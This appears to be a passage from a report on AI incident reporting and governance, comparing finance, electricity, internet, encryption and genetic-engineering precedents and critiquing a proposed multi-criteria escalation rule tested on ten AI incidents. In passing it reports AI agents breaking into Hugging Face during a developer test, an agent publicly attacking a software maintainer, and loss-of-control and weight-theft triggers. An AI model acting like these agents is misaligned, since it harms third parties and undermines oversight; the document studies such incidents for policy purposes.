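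Value at risk does not measure how far losses can exceed it. Two portfolios could both have a value at risk of $10 million, though one might lose $12 million on its worst days and the other $500 million.

Before the financial crisis, much of the data used in risk models came from calm years. Banks owned large amounts of new mortgage securities whose short histories included no nationwide fall in American house prices. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If prices followed the bell curve, even one such day would be unlikely in the whole history of the universe, so the model was evidently wrong. Models also made matters worse when they led many firms to cut their risks by selling the same assets at the same time.

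The Basel Committee later replaced value at risk in its main market-risk standard with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Expected shortfall reflects how bad the worst losses are, but banks still have to estimate it largely from past data.

In a stress test, the bank or its supervisor chooses a severe scenario, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether the bank would survive. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is, so the method resembles a deterministic test. The result can still be wrong if the scenario is too mild or the calculation is out of date. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, passed their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The regulator had not updated its model of how often borrowers default, and its scenario for house prices was milder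 than what happened.

American supervisors tested the 19 largest bank groups in 2009 and published the results. Ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. The exercise helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own.

Touzet and colleagues cite finance as a field in which risk modelling has reduced risk. This claim is plausible for ordinary losses, which banks can check against their forecasts every day. Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis supports it much less for rare disasters, which are the main reason to model the risks of advanced AI.

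In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the OCC, issued guidance on model risk, the danger of making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. They told banks to list their models, have people who did not build them challenge the assumptions, and compare forecasts with results. The guidance covered models that banks bought as well as those they built. This is good practice for AI too, but the guidance was about models that produce quantitative estimates. Checking a chatbot's advice is harder than comparing a predicted loss with the actual loss.

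### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down about 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Investigators from the two US market regulators published an account nearly five months later.

A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began reselling them rapidly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on net. As volume rose, the program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew, and the fall in prices spread from futures to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny.

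The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. The fund's program, the high-frequency traders, the buyers who withdrew and perhaps Sarao all played a part, and most of them were doing nothing unusual. An incident form with room for only one responsible system would have left out the other causes.

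Regulators responded by introducing automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast, and by ordering a consolidated audit trail, a record of every order from its placement to its completion or cancellation. The pauses arrived within weeks, but firms did not start sending data to the audit trail until 2020. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that owned the halted shares.

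The Hugging Face break-in had a similar structure, and examining any one agent would explain little. A pause triggered by unusual outside traffic could have stopped the agents before anyone understood what they were doing, and a shared record of their actions would have made the investigation quicker. A developer can pause and record agents in its own tests because they all run on its systems, just as all trades in a futures contract pass through an exchange. There is no such common point when thousands of companies run their own agents. Stopping those agents could also do harm, for instance if a hospital relied on them to prepare medication orders.

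### Harm without a price

Banks can add up different kinds of losses because they measure them all in money. A fraud, a fine and a flooded branch all reduce a bank's profit, so the Basel rules can combine them in one formula. AI harms have no agreed unit, so wrongful job rejections can't be added to broken bones, or episodes of delusion to stolen files.

DORA partly avoids this problem by counting how many thresholds an incident crosses, without converting hours or clients into euros. An AI rule could similarly set thresholds for the number of people affected, the time a faulty version stayed in use, the number of countries and the cost. It would need a separate trigger for death or severe injury, since a chatbot's advice could kill one person without crossing two of those thresholds. It would also have to count people who are not clients. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test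 that led to the break-in, and a rejected job applicant is rarely the customer of the company that built the screening model.

DORA's definition would miss many AI failures. If a lending model unfairly rejects applicants while the bank's computers run normally, the error may be serious for the applicants, but it probably does not compromise the security of any system.

Financial supervisors also have powers that AI regulators lack. They license firms, so they know which ones should report, and they can restrict or close a firm that does not cooperate. They can make a bank hold more capital when its controls are weak. A regulator could require AI developers to hold capital or insurance, which would help compensate people for financial losses but would do much less for someone who had been injured.

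Financial institutions can repair some failures afterwards. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash, a bank can refund a defrauded customer, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank during a panic. These remedies make it reasonable to let small incidents go unreported until they add up. No such remedy exists for stolen model weights, because nobody can be sure that every copy has been deleted. For that kind of event, DORA's rule on intrusions is a better guide than its €100,000 threshold.

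## How general-purpose technologies have been governed

Bank supervisors oversee banks, and nuclear regulators oversee reactors. No regulator could oversee the use of electricity in the same way, because within a few decades nearly every factory, shop and home used it.

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea in the 1990s, identified three features of such technologies: people use them across most of the economy, they keep improving, and they help their users invent new things. Their examples included the steam engine and the electric motor. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) calls electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far. Encryption and genetic engineering fit the definition less well, but they raised the same difficulty for regulators.

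General-purpose technologies are hard to govern because the same component can have uses with very different risks. One model of electric motor might turn a desk fan or raise a lift. Safety rules strict enough for the lift would make the fan far too expensive, so there seems to be good reason to regulate each use separately, but doing so can hide faults in the shared motor. If the motor's insulation melts, it can start a fire in either product, and an inspector who sees only lifts won't hear about fires in fans.

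Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were mainly interested in why people invest too little in general-purpose technologies. An inventor collects only part of the benefit that an improvement brings to users, and each user collects only part of the benefit of its own discoveries. People plausibly invest too little in incident reports for the same reason. A hospital that spends a week tracing a wrong dose to a flaw in an AI model helps every bank and airline that uses the model, but they don't pay for the work.

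### Electricity: insurers first

Fire insurers wrote some of the first American safety rules for electricity. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published a set in 1881, the year before Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station opened. Insurers charged less to cover buildings that followed such rules, according to *The Old AI* (2022), a short study by two writers who warn that they are not historians.

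Insurers had money at stake and could compare many buildings. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) recounts that one group of insurers found that electrical fires had broken out in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. The insurers could see a pattern, whereas a mill owner might have known only about his own fire and blamed a careless electrician.

In 1892 the companies insuring the Chicago World's Fair considered refusing cover because its builders had run miles of new wiring past flammable jute and plaster. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections. Merrill had earlier failed to persuade his employer to support testing electrical equipment before it went on sale. After the fair he found backers among the insurers and some electrical manufacturers, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the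 authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). His laboratory ran its first test in March 1894 with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL's *Our History*. It became UL, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

Safe fittings were little use if electricians installed them badly, but by 1896 the United States had five incompatible wiring codes. That March, 23 people from insurance, engineering, telegraph and electrical organisations met in New York to agree on a single code. They worried about overly strict rules as well as fire, and the minutes record a complaint that London's Board of Trade had held back the business by being too cautious. They sent a draft to 1,200 people in America and Europe before settling the text.

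The result was the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, which mostly sorted its rules by part of the system (power stations, outdoor lines, indoor wiring, fittings) and by voltage. It had few rules on what customers did with the current. Installers had to treat every wire as bare, "however well insulated", so that damaged insulation alone would not cause a short circuit. Each generator had to carry a plate naming its maker and capacity, and power stations had to keep their insulation test results for inspectors. Most inspectors worked for insurers, since government inspectors were rare. The National Fire Protection Association, which took over the code in 1911, says all 50 states have since adopted it.

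Fatal accidents also led governments to intervene. After overhead wires killed people in New York, the city forced companies to bury their lines, and most of its electricity was off for a short time around New Year 1890. Edison, who sold direct current, used the accidents to argue for banning his rivals' alternating current, although high-voltage lines of either kind were dangerous. *The Old AI* concludes from this that after an AI accident, lawmakers may target one company or use and miss the general cause.

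State utility regulation had a different origin from fire safety rules. Wisconsin's 1907 law followed years of anger over streetcar fares and poor service. It let the state limit rates, and in return most utilities got a local monopoly (Ranney, *Taming the jungle of public utilities*). Samuel Insull, the president of the industry's trade association, had proposed that exchange in an 1898 speech (Giberson, *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*). Someone who cites "electricity regulation" as a model for AI could therefore mean fire safety rules or price control, which different people created for different purposes.

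### Could insurers do the same for AI?

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that supporters of private auditing misread the history of UL, the product-safety tester they often cite as a precedent. In Weil's account, UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. This still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who buy it, so they have a reason to want strict tests. An AI agent can harm a company that never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face, so its customers have less reason to demand them. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check them.

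The argument about incentives is good, but the history supports it less clearly. Manufacturers helped to back Merrill's laboratory from the start, so insurers' money was not the only influence on it. Cyber insurance is a more recent and also discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' security, so insurers could price the risk but not make clients reduce it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Weil also accepts that premiums would barely reflect catastrophes too large for any insurer to pay for, and wants public oversight of those. Compulsory insurance could plausibly reduce ordinary losses, but it would do much less to prevent the disasters that California's SB 53 is meant to address.

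### The internet: standards first, laws later

Engineers, funded at first by the US Defense Department, wrote the internet's basic rules so that separate computer networks could exchange data, not in response to an accident. Anyone could comment on a proposed standard, and engineers adopted those that worked. The government handed the main network to private companies in 1995, but technical bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force still write the standards, and they sometimes refuse government requests. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, notes that the task force once rejected an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

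These standards govern how data travels, whatever it contains. Rules on how people use the internet came later and piecemeal. In the United States, Congress shielded websites from most liability for their users' posts in 1996 and restricted the collection of children's data in 1998. The EU's general data protection law took effect in 2018, and its Digital Services Act later made the largest platforms assess the risks they create for society. Vermeer sees the internet as an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology is easiest to change early, before people can foresee its effects, and is hard to change by the time they understand them.

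Incident reporting came after the standards but before most of the laws. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from machine to machine. It reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected to the internet. Universities, laboratories and military sites were running software with the same flaws, and they had no shared place to report the problem. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre was set up to collect reports of security problems and circulate fixes, but it could not license software or fine anyone.

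### Encryption: controls on a component that anyone could copy

Until the 1970s, encryption in the United States was almost entirely a government activity. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing access to them. It tried to stop public funding of the research, and someone at the agency warned a professional engineering institute that a conference on cryptography would break arms-export rules. After a public dispute and congressional hearings, the NSA began talking openly with academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review.

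The US government treated strong encryption as a munition. A company generally could not export a product with encryption above a certain strength unless it included a way for the authorities to obtain the key. The rule applied to the encryption itself, whether it protected a bank transfer or a terrorist's messages. Agreement on these controls collapsed once banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption to work online. In 1996 a National Research Council report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases over free speech also weakened the controls, and the government dismantled most of the restrictions within a few years.

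Vermeer judges that the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but not to the determined users who worried the government most. They also cost American software companies sales. To satisfy the export rules, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, which put the same flaw into many products. Many of these products kept the weak options after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force supposedly secure web connections to use them.

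### Genetic engineering: from the laboratory to the product

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a worldwide pause on certain experiments, and their colleagues complied. In 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research could resume under restrictions.

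The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the restrictions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. They bound researchers who received NIH funding, while private companies followed them voluntarily. They later added an unconditional trigger, requiring laboratories to report accidents that exposed people to certain engineered organisms, whether or not anyone fell ill.

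By the 1980s companies wanted to sell genetically engineered products, and regulators could not use laboratory rules to decide whether a new tomato was safe to eat. In 1986 the White House divided regulation among existing agencies by product. The FDA regulated food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture plants that might harm crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides. Officials reasoned that the method of making a product did not by itself make it dangerous.

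The system had trouble with a product that crossed from one use to another. In 1998 the EPA allowed farmers to grow StarLink, a maize engineered to produce its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for human food, because the insecticide might cause allergies. The agencies had divided responsibility clearly enough, but they did not discover that the maize had moved from one agency's area to another's. A laboratory working for campaign groups found traces of it in taco shells in September 2000. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. Health officials tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

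Voluntary restraint has also become harder. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, violating Chinese regulations and proceeding despite international warnings. Some other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it. When prominent scientists called for a pause on such births, many of their colleagues disagreed. The Asilomar scientists were a small community discussing a technical safety question, whereas by 2018 the field involved more people and more money, and also an ethical dispute.

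### Vermeer's conditions

Vermeer compares these last three technologies with nuclear technology, and asks which features made each form of control workable.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expensive to develop competitively | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
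| Physical parts that authorities can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries are simplifications. The "no" for the internet under risk makes sense only for its early years, and the "no" for genetic engineering under military use refers to the period around Asilomar.

He then matches the models to three kinds of AI:

- If AI could do serious and widespread harm, costs a great deal to develop and depends on physical equipment that authorities can monitor, an international body like the nuclear one might work.
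- If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to industry standards bodies, as with the internet.
- If the risks are substantial but almost anyone can build the technology, scientists and trusted public institutions could agree on norms, as with genetic engineering. Encryption is a warning here against controls that depend on stopping people from copying software.

One AI model can move between these categories. Training a frontier model takes a large stock of specialised chips, which a government can find and count. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and controlling the model becomes much more like controlling encryption. The right comparison therefore depends partly on a decision the developer makes after training, and a regulator who waits until then may be too late for nuclear-style control. Vermeer doubts that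 an Asilomar-style pause would work for AI without agreement on the risks. When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it.

Four or five histories are too few to show which feature made the difference, since they differ in every feature at once. Success is also hard to tell from luck. Writers praise Asilomar because researchers followed the rules and no disaster came, but a pause on harmless experiments would have looked just as successful, and NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1978 as the feared hazards failed to appear. Even well-documented events leave room for rival explanations. Nearly thirty states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and scholars had not agreed on why when *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken, 1994) set out three theories: the commissions were meant to curb monopolies, to protect companies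 from harsher city governments, or to reassure both companies and customers before they made long-term investments.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out that states took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the agency. They adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. The simplified account, in which the horror of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to control the bomb, leaves out this delay and compromise.

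### Regulating uses or regulating models

Many proposals for AI regulation would rely on existing authorities, with a health regulator overseeing AI in hospitals and a bank supervisor overseeing AI in banks. The UK government set out such a plan in 2023. These regulators already understand the harms in their sector and have legal powers to act there. This approach also avoids applying rules written for dangerous uses of a model to harmless ones. Microsoft's outside experts made a similar case using the examples of genome editing and nanoscience, but Microsoft still wants companies to test models as well as the products built on them.

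The rival position accepts sector rules but adds rules for the model itself. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues for this using the example of policing. A face-matching program does one job, so evaluators can measure its errors, and a test in one city gives some evidence of how it will perform in the next. A general-purpose model writes open-ended text for any task an officer can describe, and there is often no agreed standard for judging whether that text is correct. A supplier can package such a model as a specialised police tool, but the tool will still have the model's weaknesses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that some models are dangerous because of their capabilities, even before anyone has chosen a use for them.

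Relins and Birks' point about measurement also counts against their side. If nobody can say how accurate a general-purpose model is across all its uses, a model regulator cannot certify its accuracy either. The regulator could look for particular faults and dangerous abilities, and the histories are much more encouraging about looking for faults.

The wiring code and UL's tests dealt with faults that everyone wanted to prevent, such as fittings catching fire, so manufacturers, insurers and customers had reasons to cooperate. Export controls on encryption restricted an ability that many people legitimately wanted, and they failed because people could copy the code. AI developers can restrict an ability more easily than the cryptographers could while a model runs only on servers they control, because they can withdraw it from every customer at once. They lose that power once anyone can download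 the weights.

The histories also differ in who could notice the same fault turning up in unrelated places.

| Technology | Rules on the component | Rules on uses | Who could spot a fault across uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Wiring code and product tests | Separate rules for particular equipment, such as lifts | Fire insurers with many clients |
| Internet | Voluntary technical standards | Laws on privacy, platforms and particular sectors | The coordination centre, after 1988 |
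| Encryption | Export limits on strength | Rules in sectors such as banking | Mostly independent researchers |
| Genetic engineering | Laboratory guidelines | Three agencies, divided by product | Nobody reliably; campaigners found StarLink |

A hypothetical case shows why this matters for AI. Suppose a model makes the same dangerous error at random once in every 100,000 requests, and 50 organisations in different sectors each send it 20,000 requests a year. The model would make about ten errors a year. On average, 41 of the organisations would see none, eight would see one, and one would see two or more. Each of the eight would probably treat its error as an isolated event, and so would their regulators unless the regulators shared information with each other.

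The developer could find all ten if it kept the records and customers told it what had gone wrong. But no one else would know, and the developer might prefer to fix the fault quietly. Insurers could notice, as they did with the mills, if one company covered enough of the customers, but many are now retreating from covering AI. CSIS recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, run an AI incident database modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system, which could receive reports from every sector.

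Accepting such a database would not commit anyone to licensing models. The coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon collected reports about software for years without approving any programs, and a government that prefers to regulate uses could still have one office compare failures by model. The office would need to know which model was involved in each failure. Generators have had to carry their maker's name since 1897, but a patient given a wrong dose, or the nurse who gave it, may be unable to tell which company's model drafted the order.

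## A combined reporting rule tested on ten AI incidents

An office that collected reports of AI failures from every sector would need a rule for deciding which ones to act on. Gomez and colleagues built one to identify incidents that need attention from more than one country. They drew on precedents in health, finance, nuclear safety, aviation and cybersecurity, tested the rule on ten AI incidents, and compared it with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 as those laws stood in April 2026. They describe the rule in a short workshop paper and a longer companion paper, which differ enough to change some of the results.

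### The eight criteria

The team began with 27 features of an incident and kept those that would affect the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and could be established quickly. They left out intent, for example, because governments notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. An assessor works through the remaining criteria in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor has to decide | Main precedents |
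|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Whether AI was one of the causes, and how certain that is | Health: states report outbreaks before confirming the cause |
| 2. Scope | Whether the law excludes the field, such as defence | Cybersecurity: the EU's NIS2 law excludes national security |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone took a dangerous model's weights, or the developer may be unable to stop a system | Health: the always-notify list; nuclear: early notification |
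| 4. Pattern | Whether recent incidents had the same root cause | Finance: DORA's rule on recurring incidents |
| 5. Harm | Which of ten categories the harm belongs to, and whether it reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any of them | Finance: loss types and thresholds; nuclear: the event scale |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing the incident or warning others requires international action | Health: the risk of international spread |
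| 7. Irreversible harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | Finance: targets for restoring systems and data |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly averted event could have reached level 4 or 5, and whether the same failure could occur elsewhere | Aviation: investigation of near misses |

The rule has three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means others should have the information, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response. A national regulator may still have to deal with a discarded incident.

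Under criterion 4, the assessor groups incidents that share a cause and judges their combined harm. The incidents can be about 30 days apart if they involve the same model or component, 60 days for the same kind of use or users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. These periods look too short, because the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted in May and August were at least 62 days apart, so an assessor could connect them only under the 90-day limit, if at all.

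Criterion 7 extends the financial idea of recovery beyond the failed system. The assessor asks whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control, restore the model and its data, and repair the wider damage to society. At each stage, D is the share of the earlier state that nobody can recover, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (none). Since early information is poor, the assessor uses the highest plausible value. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that avoiding irreversible damage has extra value when better information may arrive later. The final test is whether D is above zero, so a permanent loss of 1% counts the same as a total loss.

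### The results

Five of the ten incidents were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese-linked hackers use Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Harm at level 4 |
| 2. Grok users create sexualised deepfakes of real people | Escalate | Combined harm across many countries |
| 3. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
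| 4. Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Combined harm across many countries |
| 5. An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Minor harm, but a failure that could spread |
| 6. Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| 7. The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
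| 8. OpenAI allegedly does not alert police to a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not judged a cause |
| 9. Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Linked incidents with harm at level 4–5 |
| 10. A Russian-linked network plants disinformation for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Harm at level 4–5 that is hard to reverse |

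The test was closer to a tabletop exercise than a measurement of accuracy. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover several kinds of risk and made all the judgements themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They had no independent set of correct answers, and no sample of routine incidents to show how often the rule raises false alarms. The five escalations also overlap, because the tenth incident is part of the ninth.

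All three discards are open to question. The companion paper excludes no field from the rule, yet the military case is discarded at criterion 2. The workshop paper resolves this by deferring to exclusions in existing laws, which discards the incident it describes as the most severe of the ten. It suggests referring such cases to another authority.

In the ricin case, nobody had established whether the accused used AI. The companion paper says assessors should provisionally keep an incident when AI's role is uncertain, so discarding this one seems to contradict the rule. If investigators had confirmed that a model gave expert help, criterion 3 would have required immediate escalation.

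The paper cites the Canadian shooting as a reason to act before anyone confirms harm. But criterion 3 would not have triggered a report before the attack, because a user's violent messages don't involve any of the listed weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. A rule for threats by users would need a separate trigger, with safeguards against reporting people who were only venting or writing fiction.

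### The Grok deepfakes

In January 2026, thousands of people on the social network X used xAI's Grok model to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the victims were children. At the peak, Grok generated about 6,700 such images an hour. The assessment went as follows:

1. AI plainly contributed, because Grok made the images.
2. No exclusion applied.
3. The case met none of the conditions for immediate escalation.
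4. The images came from the same capability and the same kind of use, so the assessors treated them as one incident. xAI could have made this connection from its own records.
5. The harm involved abusive content, privacy and people's rights. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, while the companion paper's detailed record gives the combined incident level 3.
6. Regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations, which the assessors took as evidence of harm across borders.
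7. Nobody could recall every copy, so irreversible harm gave them another reason to escalate.

Step 5 is a serious problem for the published result. The workshop paper says that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological-harm case reached level 4 in any category, yet it says both escalated through the severity test, which requires level 4. Elsewhere it rates the deepfakes' combined harm at level 4–5. The companion paper has similar contradictions, including a level 4 rating for psychological harm in its detailed record. But it also says both cases escalated because they crossed borders.

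The correct outcome depends on which version of the rule applies. The workshop paper requires both level 4 harm and spread across borders, so a level 3 incident should produce only an alert. The companion paper requires escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, whatever its severity. That version explains the deepfake result, but it would also escalate a case in which a chatbot gave bad refund advice to one customer in France and another in Spain. Including a few routine cases in the test would have revealed this problem.

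The severity scale caused much of the trouble. Level 4 mostly describes tangible harm, and assessors cannot combine level 3 harm in several categories into a higher rating. The scale also makes no allowance for child victims. Counting how many thresholds an incident meets, as DORA does, would let level 3 harm in several categories justify escalation, but regulators would still have to agree on what level 3 means for psychological harm or loss of dignity.

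### The Moltbook database

Moltbook's exposed database was different because the possible harm was much worse than the known harm. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz got into it in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. An attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate AI agents, some of which had financial permissions. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

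At criterion 1, the assessors kept the case with only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause, since an exposed database is mainly a cybersecurity failure. The case involved no excluded field, immediate trigger or earlier pattern. They rated the actual harm to privacy and finances at level 2–3 and found no need for international action on spread or permanent damage. Under criterion 8, however, the case resulted in an alert because the harm could have reached level 4 or 5 if thieves had used the tokens, and other agent platforms might have had the same weakness.

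An alert seems sensible, because other platforms could check their own databases. The near-miss classification is less certain, because only Moltbook holds the access logs that might show whether someone malicious got in before Wiz. If the exposed addresses belonged to people in two countries, the companion paper's rule on confirmed harm could also have required escalation, even though the actual harm was modest.

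### Four faults in current laws

Gomez and colleagues also use the cases to identify four faults in existing laws. The evidence for these faults is stronger than the test results because readers can check most of it against the legal texts.

The EU AI Act and SB 53 usually require confirmed harm before a developer must report an incident. But a developer may see its model help someone design a weapon, or discover that someone has copied its weights, without learning what happened next. Under the proposed rule, developers would escalate an event before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences. This is a good argument for reporting stolen weights immediately.

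They mistakenly say that SB 53 makes a theft of weights reportable if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage, and cite section 1107. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places that section in the Labor Code, and AGORA's copy of the law shows that the chapter containing it concerns reports by employees. The developer's duty to report is in a different code, where the clause on weights, which Sidhu and colleagues also quote, covers only death or bodily injury. A theft that led only to property damage would not meet that clause, so the gap is wider than the workshop paper suggests, which strengthens its argument. The companion paper gives the correct wording in its summary of the law but repeats the error in its analysis.

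Judging incidents one at a time is another fault, as the deepfakes show. SB 53 has no procedure for combining related incidents, as the paper says, but the paper overstates the role of the phrase "a single incident". That phrase appears only in the definition of catastrophic risk, not in the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control.

Some legal thresholds are also impractical for a developer to test. To apply the EU clause on fundamental rights, someone would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in the developer's data. "Serious harm" to health is also hard to identify when the developer cannot see what happens to users after a conversation.

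The paper discusses the figures for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 under the same heading. They are much easier to test, but so high that they miss moderate harm. The paper's example is a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. A clearer definition would help with the EU's clauses, but SB 53 would need a lower threshold or an additional trigger.

The remaining fault is that the laws require separate events even when the harm is ongoing. A person may gradually become more dependent on a chatbot without having any single conversation that anyone would report, so there would be no incidents to combine.

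### Tolerances for continuing harm

The paper's main example of a standing condition is psychological harm from chatbots. It cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users (around 500,000 people, by the paper's estimate) showed risk factors such as psychosis or mania. It also cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

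These figures justify monitoring, but they do not measure harm that chatbots caused. Some of the ChatGPT users would have had psychosis or mania anyway, and the Anthropic study measured potential harm, not what happened to people afterwards. In medical terms, the OpenAI figure is closer to a count of adverse events than of adverse reactions. Measuring how much harm the chatbot added would require comparing its users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

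The rule's test for spread across borders also fails for a standing condition. A chatbot available worldwide can meet that test every day, so officials would either keep escalating the same problem or learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues instead propose tolerances like those banks use for fraud. Developers would report a sudden rise above the normal rate, a sustained increase, or a rate above an agreed limit.

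The paper argues that this has to happen in three steps: agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances. Without common categories, regulators could not compare OpenAI's count of mental health risk factors with Anthropic's count of disempowerment. Even the companion paper describes OpenAI's figures inconsistently, giving about 500,000 people with risk factors including suicidal ideation in one place and more than 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania in another.

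Monitoring methods must also stay comparable over time. If a developer improves the software that detects signs of psychosis, the recorded rate may rise even if users are no worse off. The developer could account for this by running the new software on a sample of old conversations, if it had kept them and had permission to use them.

A reliable baseline also requires a lot of data. In an invented example, 0.07% of users normally show a particular warning sign, and the developer must report a 25% increase, to 0.0875%. If it checks 10,000 users a week, it should expect about seven cases, but the count could easily vary from two to 12 by chance. The increase would add fewer than two cases, so the developer could not reliably detect it. If it checks a million users a week, it should expect about 700 cases, and usually between 650 and 750, so a rise to 875 would be easy to detect.

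A large developer could collect that much data, but a small company using its model probably could not. The paper predicts that baselines will require developers to pool their data. Someone would also have to check that developers had not chosen an unusually bad period as their baseline, which would make later harm look normal.

A tolerance based only on a rate would still miss increases caused by growth in the number of users. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, twice as many people would show the warning sign without triggering a report. Regulators would therefore need to track the number of people affected as well as the rate.

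## Applying other sectors' risk models to AI

A developer needs a risk model to set a tolerance for a disaster that has never happened, because it has no record of past cases to use, as it does for a harm it observes every week. Touzet and colleagues compared how five sectors build and use such models: nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and military submarines. All five combine deterministic tests with probabilistic estimates, but in very different proportions.

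Banks rely mostly on probabilities. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, which rules out probability estimates. Submarine engineers do use probabilities for new hazards with no test record, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

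Of the five sectors, cybersecurity is probably the most similar to AI. Attackers change their methods, and companies often keep breaches secret, so analysts have little data on rare and costly attacks. The sector's best-known method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, still produces an expected loss in dollars per year, though analysts often simplify the calculation by treating the factors as independent.

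For advanced AI, nearly every serious hazard is as new as the submarine's batteries. Most attempts to model AI risk therefore start with probabilities.

### Why a test score is not a risk

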